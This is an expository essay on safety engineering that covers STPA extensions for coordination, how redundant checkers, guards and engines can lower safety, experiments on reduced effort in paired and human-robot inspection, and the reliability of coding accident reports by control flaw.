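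Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. The thesis also connects the results to decisions about the system's architecture. In the pump example, designers could see that the overload scenario comes from their decision to let either computer start cooling on its own, and could reconsider that decision before building anything.

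### How the list grows

With *n* controllers that can each give or withhold *m* commands, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations, before any differences in context or timing.

| Controllers | One command each | Two commands each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Nobody could review a million rows by hand, and most would add nothing new. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep the number of rows manageable and automate part of the search. For example, ten pumps, each with its own computer, have 1,024 combinations, but an analyst can sort these into three groups by whether none, one or more than one pump is running. Only the group with one pump running is safe, and it contains ten combinations. The analyst can therefore review three rows instead of 1,024 and reach the same conclusion.

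The analyst has to choose groups that don't mix safe and unsafe combinations. Two groups, "no pump" and "at least one pump", would separate out the obvious danger of a reactor without cooling, but the second would include combinations that overload the supply, and an analyst who marked it safe would miss the overload. Grouping by the number of pumps also fails if the pumps differ. If pump 3 is too weak to cool the reactor alone, "one pump running" is no longer always safe, and the analyst has to split that group. Splitting only the mixed groups keeps the work manageable, but the analyst needs some knowledge of the system to notice them.

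Like ordinary STPA, the search covers only the controllers and commands in the analyst's model. In the steelworks, an analyst who listed what the blast furnace and transport departments could do would have found the combination in which neither repaired the signal, but only if the list included "repair the signal". This still improves on examining only tasks that already have an owner, because an analyst can list a command without deciding whose job it is.

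### Later uses

Most of the later studies come from people who worked with Johnson or Leveson. Three of these studies used STPA-Coordination for military systems. Pennington and colleagues applied it to a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, and reported that building the analysis in a standard engineering modelling language took 54 hours. The later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system, so automation probably could not remove much of the work in those steps.

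Two theses supervised by Johnson applied the method. Shea (2025), in *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements*, used it while the US military was acquiring a small drone. The analysis produced 41 design considerations for the preliminary design review and 78 for the critical design review, held later when the design is more detailed. Matarazzo (2025), in *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, derived 139 design constraints for a team of autonomous satellites. That study examined coordination between levels of a hierarchy, so the method also applies to controllers that are not peers.

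STPA-Teaming has fewer published uses. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies it to aircraft that communicate by laser. Each aircraft has to point its beam accurately at the other while both are moving, so they can lose the link even if all the equipment works. Bishop's scenarios include component failures and flaws within single controllers as well as coordination flaws.

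The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which is outside the American group, has also used STPA-Coordination. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day course that certifies people to operate the Valkyrie drone swarm. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks to the drones, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers applied the method to two sessions on 1 February 2024, using voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. High wind interrupted one session, and the other took place in poor visibility under low cloud.

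Stensrud and colleagues found breakdowns involving all nine elements of coordination. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly when they were switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so often that operators missed other cues. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether they would continue a task. The researchers recommend an interface that shows more clearly who has authority to give commands, and training in more varied scenarios.

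These findings are practical, and an analysis of the drones alone could easily have missed the confusion over orders. But the staff applied the method because they had already observed coordination problems on the course, so it organised known problems at least as much as it discovered new ones. Stensrud and colleagues say that their approach was more complete than ad hoc methods could be, but they did not have another team analyse the same sessions by other means. They also say that the resulting constraints and training directly improved coordination, but they report no measurements from before and after the changes.

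### How good the evidence is

Leveson says that hundreds of evaluations have compared STPA with traditional methods, and that in all of them STPA identified more critical requirements or design flaws. This record is less impressive if unfavourable results went unpublished or if people who already favour STPA conducted many of the evaluations, as they did for the coordination extensions. The main comparisons for those extensions come from Kopeikin's and Johnson's own theses. Johnson also co-wrote *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), one of the applications that Stensrud and colleagues cite as having demonstrated the method's usefulness.

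It is reasonable for a method's inventor to test it first, since a beginner might apply it badly. But the inventor also knows what the method should find, and a second analysis of a system tends to find something new regardless of the method. A fair comparison would also count the problems that the earlier analysis found and the new one missed.

The number of findings is a poor measure. The same danger in the pumps counts as two unsafe combinations or four unsafe control actions, depending on the format. Shea's 78 design considerations and Matarazzo's 139 constraints are little help in judging which system was more dangerous or which analysis was better. A long list can even do harm if designers spend their time on minor items. More informative measures would be how many findings led to a design change and whether independent engineers thought those changes necessary.

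None of these studies shows that the methods prevented an accident, which would be very hard to show because serious accidents are rare and some of the systems are still concepts. Researchers could more easily test whether the methods find flaws that matter. They could give several independent teams the same number of hours to analyze the same system, which has known coordination flaws, and randomly assign some teams to ordinary STPA and others to an extended version. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with other techniques for software, so the general approach is feasible. The main difficulty would be choosing the flaws. Taking them from Johnson's nine elements or Kopeikin's nine dynamics would give the extended methods an unfair advantage, so it would be better to take them from accidents that happened after the methods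 were published.

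## Why adding controllers can reduce safety

An organisation that discovers nobody was doing a task, such as testing the Milstar load tape, may assign it to two people. Engineers call this *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job fails only if every way fails. The argument for redundancy is that if one checker misses 10% of faults, and a second independently misses 10%, only 1% will get past both. A third such checker would reduce this to 0.1%.

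Checkers are rarely independent, because some faults are hard for anyone to see and colleagues often share the same training and displays. If each checker misses a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, the fraction that gets past both is

p² + r p(1 − p).

With p = 10% and r = 0.3, this is 3.7%. That is much better than the 10% one checker would miss, but nearly four times the 1% that two independent checkers would miss. The correlation also limits the benefit of better checkers. Dividing the formula by p gives r + p(1 − r), the fraction of one checker's misses that the second also misses, and this can never fall below r. Two checkers who each miss 1%, with the same correlation, let through 0.31% of faults, about 30 times the figure for independent ones.

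A checker who knows about the other may also take less care. If both relax and each independently misses a fraction q of faults, the pair is worse than one careful checker when q² is greater than p. For p = 10%, that happens when q exceeds about 32%. At q = 35%, 12.25% of faults get through. Each checker has to miss more than three times as many faults before the pair becomes worse, so relaxation alone will often reduce the benefit of redundancy without reversing it. Correlation lowers this threshold. With r = 0.3, the pair becomes worse than one careful checker once each misses more than 22%.

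Two checkers also need a rule for what happens when they disagree. Suppose each checker independently misses 10% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound items.

| Arrangement | Faults that get through | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Two, and either can reject an item | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two, and both must agree to reject it | 19% | 0.25% |

The second arrangement is a good choice if rejecting a sound item does little harm. But when the second person is a controller who can act on the process, an unnecessary action can also be hazardous, as when a pilot aborts a landing at a busy airport. Adding a controller may then replace one kind of accident with another.

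### One cause that defeats every backup

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire: an extra component may cause all the others to fail, people may leave the work to each other, and organisations may take more risks because they have a backup.

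Sagan illustrates the danger of an extra component with an airliner's engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An additional engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With n engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

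1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

The first part is the chance that at least one engine fails catastrophically, and the last term is the chance that they all simply stop.

| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

Two engines are best, and three are worse than one. Real engines are far more reliable, but the order stays the same when failures are rare. The result depends much more on the assumption that 40% of failures spread to the other engines. If only 1% spread, and each engine still failed on one flight in ten, three engines would be best. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis to choose two engines for the 777.

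An outside event can also disable every copy at once. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, though the crew later restarted them. The aviation industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Because the industry trusted redundancy, pilots learned a mistaken process model that could have led them to disregard correct feedback.

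A larger guard force is more likely to include an insider who helps the attackers, which is the equivalent of an engine fire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This shows that the danger is real, but not that guards are unusually dishonest, since they may make up a large share of the people with access to valuables.

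Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force may also cope better with an insider. If three attackers strike and one guard changes sides, a force of five is in serious trouble, but a force of 20 should be little affected. With more guards, a site can also require that two people always be present where one insider could cause a catastrophe. Whether an insider resembles an engine fire therefore depends on how much damage one guard can do alone.

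### Software and the cost of complexity

Redundancy is difficult to apply to software because copies of a program contain the same errors. The two navigation units on Ariane 5 failed within a fraction of a second of each other for this reason. An obvious remedy is to write different versions of the program and have the system compare their outputs.

NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft that used two versions of its computer-based control system. Leveson, citing a 1988 account by Mackall, reports that every software problem found in the tests came from the redundancy management system, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. The much simpler control software worked perfectly.

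This result comes from only one aircraft, and it cannot show how well the redundancy would have worked if the control software had contained an error, because the tests found none. But it does show that a redundancy manager is itself a controller. It needs an algorithm for choosing between the versions and a model of which ones are working, and either can be wrong.

Mechanical safeguards can create new hazards too. Farnam Street describes a 1966 accident (misdated 1996 in the article) at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, in which an emergency safety device broke off and blocked a pipe, stopping the flow of coolant to the core.

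*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses the difference between random failures and design errors to explain a long disagreement about redundancy. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly affects others. He thought adding redundancy to such systems only makes them more complex. Researchers who studied organisations with very good safety records disagreed. On aircraft carriers, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing aircraft.

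Leveson and colleagues think each side was describing a different kind of system. Redundancy can prevent accidents when components fail at random and the system is loosely coupled, which leaves time and room to recover. It does not protect against an error in the system's design. They also consider redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to improve safety. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or using connectors that fit together in only one way. That ranking is plausible where such a change is possible, but airports cannot remove the hazard from passengers' luggage by redesigning it, so screeners still have to look for weapons.

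### Taking more risk because there is a backup

A backup can also encourage people to operate a system more dangerously. Sagan cites research that found poisonings increased after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents began to leave the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the first O-ring would seal too slowly in the cold. Four senior managers at the company initially supported a postponement, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. The cold made both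 O-rings less resilient, and both failed.

The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal results as normal. Sagan objects that neither fully explains why the managers did not wait for warmer weather, and quotes one manager as saying that the second seal would work if the first was slow. The quote is good evidence that the backup affected the decision, but it does not rule out the competing explanations, since managers under pressure to launch would have welcomed a reason to think launching was safe.

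In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force to see how Sagan's three mechanisms interact. Hiring more guards first improved security and then reduced it, because more of them became infiltrators. Lower effort by the guards made hiring less efficient and worsened the effect of infiltration. Taking more risk left the system more vulnerable to an infiltrator but did not make it backfire by itself. The results depend on assumptions, including that the organisation hires more guards without improving its ability to supervise them. The simulation therefore clarifies Sagan's argument but is not independent evidence for it.

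### How much less each person does

*Diffusion of responsibility* is people's tendency to do less when they think others are responsible too. John Darley and Bibb Latané published the best-known experiment on it, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. Then one of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% sought help before the voice fell silent, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four.

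The drop is very large, but it does not show that a victim is worse off with more bystanders. If the other listeners had been real and had each decided independently, the chance that at least one would seek help would have been 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, with two listeners and 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, with five. Both are almost the same as for a single listener, so the additional people would have made little difference. In practice, bystanders who can see each other may all stay calm because everyone else looks calm, and their decisions would then be correlated.

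Sagan's model of guards assumes a more harmful effect. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with two other assumptions, in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. If guards fail independently and each has effectiveness e, a force of n guards has effectiveness 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

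| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A force of six is useless only in Sagan's version. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, partly because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect such a collapse. This is weak evidence, since the managers may share the belief in numbers that Sagan criticises. More importantly, Bunn notes that no public data showed how strong the effect was. Effectiveness might even rise at first as guards are added. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay.

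Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much people relax when they work in pairs. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people operated a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening the underlying data. Some did all the tasks alone, while others believed a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint performance counted.

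Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked about 112 on average, and those with a partner checked about 85. This 25% drop is slightly larger than the one-fifth drop that Sagan assumes for a second guard. Together, partners checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if both had checked as many as the lone operators and had chosen independently what to check. Sharing the task therefore eliminated about half of the potential gain, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the remaining gain was real. The automation never made an error, so the experiment measured only checking.

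Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added automation failures for people to find. Participants who shared the monitoring and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, and the pairs again did better than one person.

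A second person can still help when each partner's detection rate drops by 25%. If a lone operator finds a fraction d of failures and each partner finds 0.75d, partners who miss failures independently will together find more than the lone operator when d is below about 89%. Pairs can lose their advantage because the lone operators were already very good or because both partners overlooked the same failures. For redundancy to backfire through reduced effort alone, Sagan's argument would require pairs to perform worse than one person, and they did not perform significantly worse in either experiment.

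### Checking one after the other

In many workplaces, a second person checks the work after the first has finished. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with images that imitated mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and used a small movable window to bring parts of each image into focus. The computer recorded where they looked and for how long.

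In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's results. People with a partner worked as hard as people on their own. Partners' combined detection rate was 70.9%, compared with 39.8% for a lone inspector. Two independent lone inspectors would have found 64.9%. The pairs exceeded this figure because their members individually found slightly more targets, although that difference was not statistically significant. If partners' misses had been independent, their combined rate would have been about 73%, so they missed the same targets slightly more often than chance would predict. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for a lone inspector.

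In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they were not significantly faster than people working alone. In the last part of the session, first and second inspectors combined detected 67% of targets, compared with 36% for lone inspectors. Here too, any reduction in effort was much too small to cancel the benefit of a second inspector.

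How much the second person relaxes seems to depend on the first person's record. In a study of document checking that Cymek reviews, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable reader, but not after a less reliable one. This is understandable, because a reliable first reader leaves little for even a careful second reader to find, but the second reader is there to catch the few errors that remain.

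The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. Interviews with healthcare staff suggest that people double-checking medication doses can take less responsibility, make less effort, neglect the checks under time pressure, and defer to more senior colleagues. The interviews don't measure how many errors these problems cause. The few studies that compare one-person with two-person checks in high-consequence industries have not shown that two people detect more errors, though small studies can easily miss a modest benefit. In mammography, some studies found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

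### Sharing the work with a machine

People may rely on a machine in much the same way. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but it then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2.

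Both groups searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same area, so measuring only their visible effort would have revealed no problem. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects without paying full attention. They didn't measure attention directly, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

The robot and a student together still performed far better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place, each team found about 94, or 98%, while students working alone found about 80%. Working after the robot led students to miss about one additional defect per session, but they would have missed many more without it. A company that already used the robot would instead be deciding whether to add an inspector, who would reduce missed defects from five to about two, or to about one if fully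 attentive.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue that people may similarly follow an AI system's recommendations without thinking them through. Their article reviews how this could arise and how to reduce it, but does not establish how often it happens. The robot experiment is only indirect evidence about AI, because the robot did not inspect anything and the researchers chose its errors in advance. A real AI system might miss the same defects that people find difficult, which would make the team perform worse than these figures suggest.

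### When a second checker helps

Supporters of redundancy can reply that these problems come from poor arrangements, and that a second check works if it is independent of the first, is a different kind of check, and has one person responsible for it. The evidence for these conditions varies.

Attributing results to individuals has the most direct experimental support, since pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* regained their advantage when they expected personal feedback. But it isn't always necessary. Participants in Cymek's first inspection experiment worked as hard as people on their own, even though they knew that only the team's combined result would count. They had a single task, whereas the plant operators had three and could give more attention to the two that were theirs alone. Individual feedback may therefore matter most when people are busy.

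Hiding the first checker's results probably helps maintain the second checker's effort. In two earlier experiments with simulated chemical production, Cymek and Manzey found reduced effort only when the second person could see the first one's ratings. Even then, pairs found more defects than one person did. In the later inspection experiments, pairs did about equally well whether or not the second inspector saw the first one's marks. Independent checks are therefore a sensible precaution, but the evidence does not show that a second check loses its value when the checker can see the first one's results.

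The case for using different kinds of checks rests more on engineering than on these experiments. A second wheel-speed sensor cannot correct the first when the wheels lock, but a measurement of the aircraft's deceleration can. Different designs do not guarantee different errors, though, as neural networks with separate training data and designs have sometimes made correlated errors on the same image-recognition task. Giving the networks data from different sensors reduced the correlation more, but did not remove it. Correlated errors also matter when one AI system monitors another.

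An organisation can measure some of this overlap by planting known faults. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into scans of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. If each of two checkers misses 10% of the planted faults and both miss 4%, the correlation between their misses is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33, and the second checker catches 60% of the faults that the first misses. Bunn proposed mock attacks to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance, although guards who know they are in an exercise are less likely to leave the work to each other. Planted faults can also test only for the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

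## Coding incidents by control flaw and how far coders agree

An organisation can study its past incidents to find problems that nobody thought to test for. If it classifies enough reports by control flaw, it can in principle learn whether, for example, missing feedback causes more incidents than late commands. The counts are useful only if different people classify the same report in much the same way.

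### From a report to rows of data

Coders start by choosing a control structure. A single accident can have its own, but a set of accidents needs a shared one so that each link means the same thing in every report. Coders then pick out the contributory factors, which are each report's statements about what helped cause the accident. They assign each factor to a command or feedback link and decide what was wrong with that link.

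Puisa, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling causal factors of maritime incidents and accidents*, illustrate the procedure with a fire on the cruise ship *Le Boreal* in 2015. An engineer working alone at night set out to replace a clogged fuel filter. The engineer opened the wrong one, which belonged to another generator and was under pressure, and a fire broke out at once because part of the exhaust was hot and poorly insulated. Puisa and colleagues coded eleven flawed interactions, including these five:

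| Factor | Link | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer opened the wrong filter | Engineer's action on the machinery | Wrong action |
| No warning or marking on the filter cover | Machinery's feedback to the engineer | Not given |
| Engineer did not know the insulation was loose | Safety equipment's feedback to the engineer | Not given |
| Company had not assessed the risk of working alone at night | Company's control of the ship | Not given |
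| Builder did not tell the company about the hazard | Builder's communication with the company | Not given |

Reasonable coders could differ over the first row. The French investigators thought a faulty visual memory had misled the engineer, so a coder using Leveson's 2004 list might choose a mistaken process model. Another might choose missing feedback, because a marked cover would have corrected the mistake. A third might choose the control algorithm, because the engineer did not wait for a colleague who was due in the morning. Coders using the scheme from Puisa and colleagues avoid this choice because they record that the action was wrong without recording why.

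The last row is open to a different objection, because it does not appear in the investigators' report. Puisa and colleagues inferred it, reasoning that the company would not have run the ship with such a hazard if it had known. A stricter coder would leave the row out. The missing marking also appears twice in their full table, once as absent feedback to the engineer and once as a design error by the builder, so one omission adds two to the total.

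### Studies of whole sets of reports

Puisa and colleagues later coded 188 investigation reports on passenger ships from 2007 to 2017, and knew of no earlier study that had applied STAMP to a set of maritime accidents. They found 1,250 flawed interactions. For each one, they recorded whether control, feedback or both had failed, whether the action or information was missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration, and whether the official conclusions had included the interaction.

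The most common flaws, with 304 instances, were between the company that managed a ship and the ship. Typically the company had overlooked a hazard or provided too little training, or the crew had not reported the ship's problems properly. Poor control of equipment by the crew and hazards missed by designers were also common. Regulators and classification societies, which certify ships, appeared less often. When they did, they had mostly failed to exercise the required control, and the information they received from companies was mostly wrong.

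Puisa and colleagues conclude that individual human errors and equipment failures played a marginal role. This follows partly from their assumption that people with accurate information, the right training and suitable tools do not act unsafely, which led the coders to look for a higher-level flaw behind every unsafe act. The assumption is a good way to avoid stopping at human error, but the study cannot test it because the coding relies on it.

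In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 "disengagements", in which a self-driving test car in California returned control to its human driver. They drew a control structure using STPA, then used a program that matched key phrases to classify the reports by type of fault. They excluded Tesla because the program could not classify 98% of its reports. They attributed 64% of the remaining disengagements to machine learning (about 44% to perception and about 20% to planning and control).

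The 64% depends heavily on Banerjee and colleagues' decision to count outside causes, such as what Waymo logged as a "recklessly behaving road user", as perception problems. In one of these cases, a Waymo car stopped before a right turn and then edged forward to see the traffic. The driver behind thought it was making the turn, moved off and hit it. Waymo blamed the other driver, while Banerjee and colleagues blamed the car's perception and decisions. Calling this a coordination flaw would be at least as natural, since neither driver, human or automated, could tell what the other was about to do. Their scheme had no category for coordination, so the totals contain no coordination flaws.

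*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) instead used an algorithm to group disengagement reports by their wording, and the researchers then named the groups. The groups include "complex navigation difficulties" and a "multifactorial incident spectrum", neither of which corresponds to a part of the control loop.

The largest medical study is *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2013), which Leveson co-wrote. The researchers used a program to analyse 4,798 reports about the da Vinci surgical robot. About 91% involved a malfunction, most often a burnt or broken piece of an instrument. But they applied CAST only to examples of injuries and deaths, so the large counts describe malfunctions and not control flaws. The University of Illinois' *Study questions safety of popular robotic surgical device* describes a plan to extract STAMP's causal factors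 from such reports automatically. That would be harder than finding a word like "broken", because few reports are likely to state what the surgeon believed or who should have given a warning.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, uses schemes other than STAMP's. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), one of its two most prominent taxonomies classifies the harm, and the other classifies the system's goals, methods and technical failures. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes adding a field for causes, which could hold control flaws. This field would be hard for outsiders to fill in. For example, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says they would need the developer's records to find out whether instructions to the people who rated a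 model's answers had biased its training. Coders would also need a control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that investigators reuse the one drawn for a hazard analysis before the incident, which would save time and give different investigators the same starting point.

### Why the counts follow the investigators

A flaw enters the data only if an investigator looked for it, found it and wrote it down. Puisa and colleagues acknowledge that investigators stop at some point and select what to include. The reports they studied ranged from 5 to 180 pages, and a third came from one British agency, so that agency's habits influence the totals. Official conclusions most often omitted flaws outside the ship and its company, where investigators were least accustomed to look.

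Gaps in the reports can distort comparisons between flaws. Puisa and colleagues counted 304 flawed interactions between company and ship. They could justify only 24 between shipbuilder and company, though they believe the true number was higher. If, for illustration, coders could detect 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second from the reports, the true numbers would be about 338 and 240, and the ratio between them would be about 1.4 instead of 13.

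The way the control structure is drawn also affects how many flaws are counted at each link. In the maritime control structure, a single link between company and ship covers training, staffing, procedures and reporting, while the crew is divided into captain, mates, helmsman, engineers and others. A broad link collects more flaws than a narrow one. If the researchers had drawn four links between company and ship, each would have had a smaller count, and a different link might have had the highest.

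Changes in reporting can also change the counts. The maker of the da Vinci robot attributed a rise in reports between 2011 and 2012 to a change in its own reporting practice. Alemzadeh and colleagues were not fully persuaded, since sudden changes had occurred before, but they agreed that the database is unreliable for estimating true incident rates because many incidents go unreported. They also found about 103 reports filed as malfunctions or "other" that described injuries.

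### An experiment with 30 analysts

Puisa and colleagues cross-checked their coding but give no figure for how often the coders agreed. Hulme and colleagues (2023) measured agreement in the most detail, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They had 30 people, mostly safety practitioners and researchers, analyse the same accident twice, four weeks apart. The accident happened in Arizona in March 2018, when an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian.

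Each participant used CAST and two other methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. In AcciMap, analysts place factors on levels that run from equipment up to government, then draw the relationships between the factors. In AcciNet, they assign factors to tasks in a network and classify the factors. Participants practised each method on the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. For CAST, the organisers supplied a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links and a list of 17 factors. Participants assigned each factor to a link and classified it as a type of control or feedback failure.

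To compare two analyses, Hulme and colleagues treated one as a prediction of the other. A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both, a false alarm (FA) appears only in the first, a miss (M) appears only in the second, and a correct rejection (CR) is an option that neither analyst chose. The hit rate and false alarm rate are

H / (H + M) and FA / (FA + CR).

The Matthews correlation combines all four numbers:

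(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)].

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if the two sets of choices are unrelated.

Suppose two analysts place each of 17 factors on one of 14 links and agree on 10 factors. This gives 10 hits, 7 false alarms and 7 misses. The other 214 of the 238 possible placements are correct rejections. The hit rate is 10/17, or 0.59, the false alarm rate is 7/221, or 0.03, and the correlation is 0.56.

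The false alarm rate says little here. Hulme and colleagues considered anything below 0.2 acceptable, but two analysts who disagreed about every single factor would have a rate of only 17/221, or 0.08, because there are so many links that neither of them chose. Hulme and colleagues recognise that the abundance of correct rejections kept this rate low. The hit rate and the correlation are more informative, and for CAST they were:

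| | Between analysts (median) | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, placing a factor on a link | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Hit rate, classifying the flaw | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Hit rate, both steps combined | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 |

All the hit rates fell short of 0.8, the level Hulme and colleagues considered acceptable. Of the 90 comparisons between analysts, 14 exceeded that level for placing factors and three for classifying them.

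Analysts seem to have agreed with each other about the type of flaw more often than with their own earlier classifications, but the two columns describe different groups. The comparison between analysts used only the second attempts of ten experienced participants, who had by then received the training twice. The comparison over time used all 30 participants and included their first attempts, when most were new to CAST. Some of the inconsistency over time may therefore come from people learning the method and changing their minds for good reasons.

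Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with CAST (correlation 0.49) than with AcciMap (0.31) or AcciNet (0.34). Over time, the three methods were about equally consistent (0.47 to 0.49). CAST's advantage over AcciMap is probably due largely to differences in the tasks. Analysts agreed almost as well when placing factors on AcciMap's levels (0.57) as on CAST's links (0.61). AcciMap did worse in its second step, with a hit rate of 0.27, because participants had to find relationships among 37 factors instead of choosing from a short list of flaws. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the result, because the 90 comparisons came from ten people and included each pair twice, once in each direction.

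### When analysts have to find the factors

Hulme and colleagues supplied the factors to isolate the effect of the methods. This removed a main source of disagreement, since coders of a real report first have to decide what counts as a factor. They also supplied a finished control structure, which removed another source of disagreement, and they expect that agreement would have been worse if participants had drawn their own.

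In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues asked 14 risk managers in outdoor education to find and code the factors in ten one-page incident reports. The taxonomy came from Jens Rasmussen's work, not from STAMP, and had 325 specific codes under broader headings. For one incident, the number of specific codes each person selected ranged from 7 to 67.

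Goode and colleagues had told participants not to go beyond the reports, but some did. One selected codes for government and regulators in every incident because the sector had no enforceable standards. That criticism may well be fair, but it came from the coder's own knowledge. Participants also disagreed about whether to code misused equipment as a problem with the equipment or the person. Agreement fell as the codes became more specific. On a scale from 0 for random answers to 1 for perfect agreement, it averaged 0.44 for the ten broadest headings and 0.37 at the next level down.

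The best evidence on how far STAMP analysts agree when they choose causal factors freely comes from analyses of the *Sewol* ferry, which sank off South Korea in 2014. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two published STAMP analyses and two AcciMap analyses of the sinking. The causal factors in the STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for AcciMap. Across the two methods, the overlap was only 8%, so the choice of method seems to have mattered far more than the choice of analyst.

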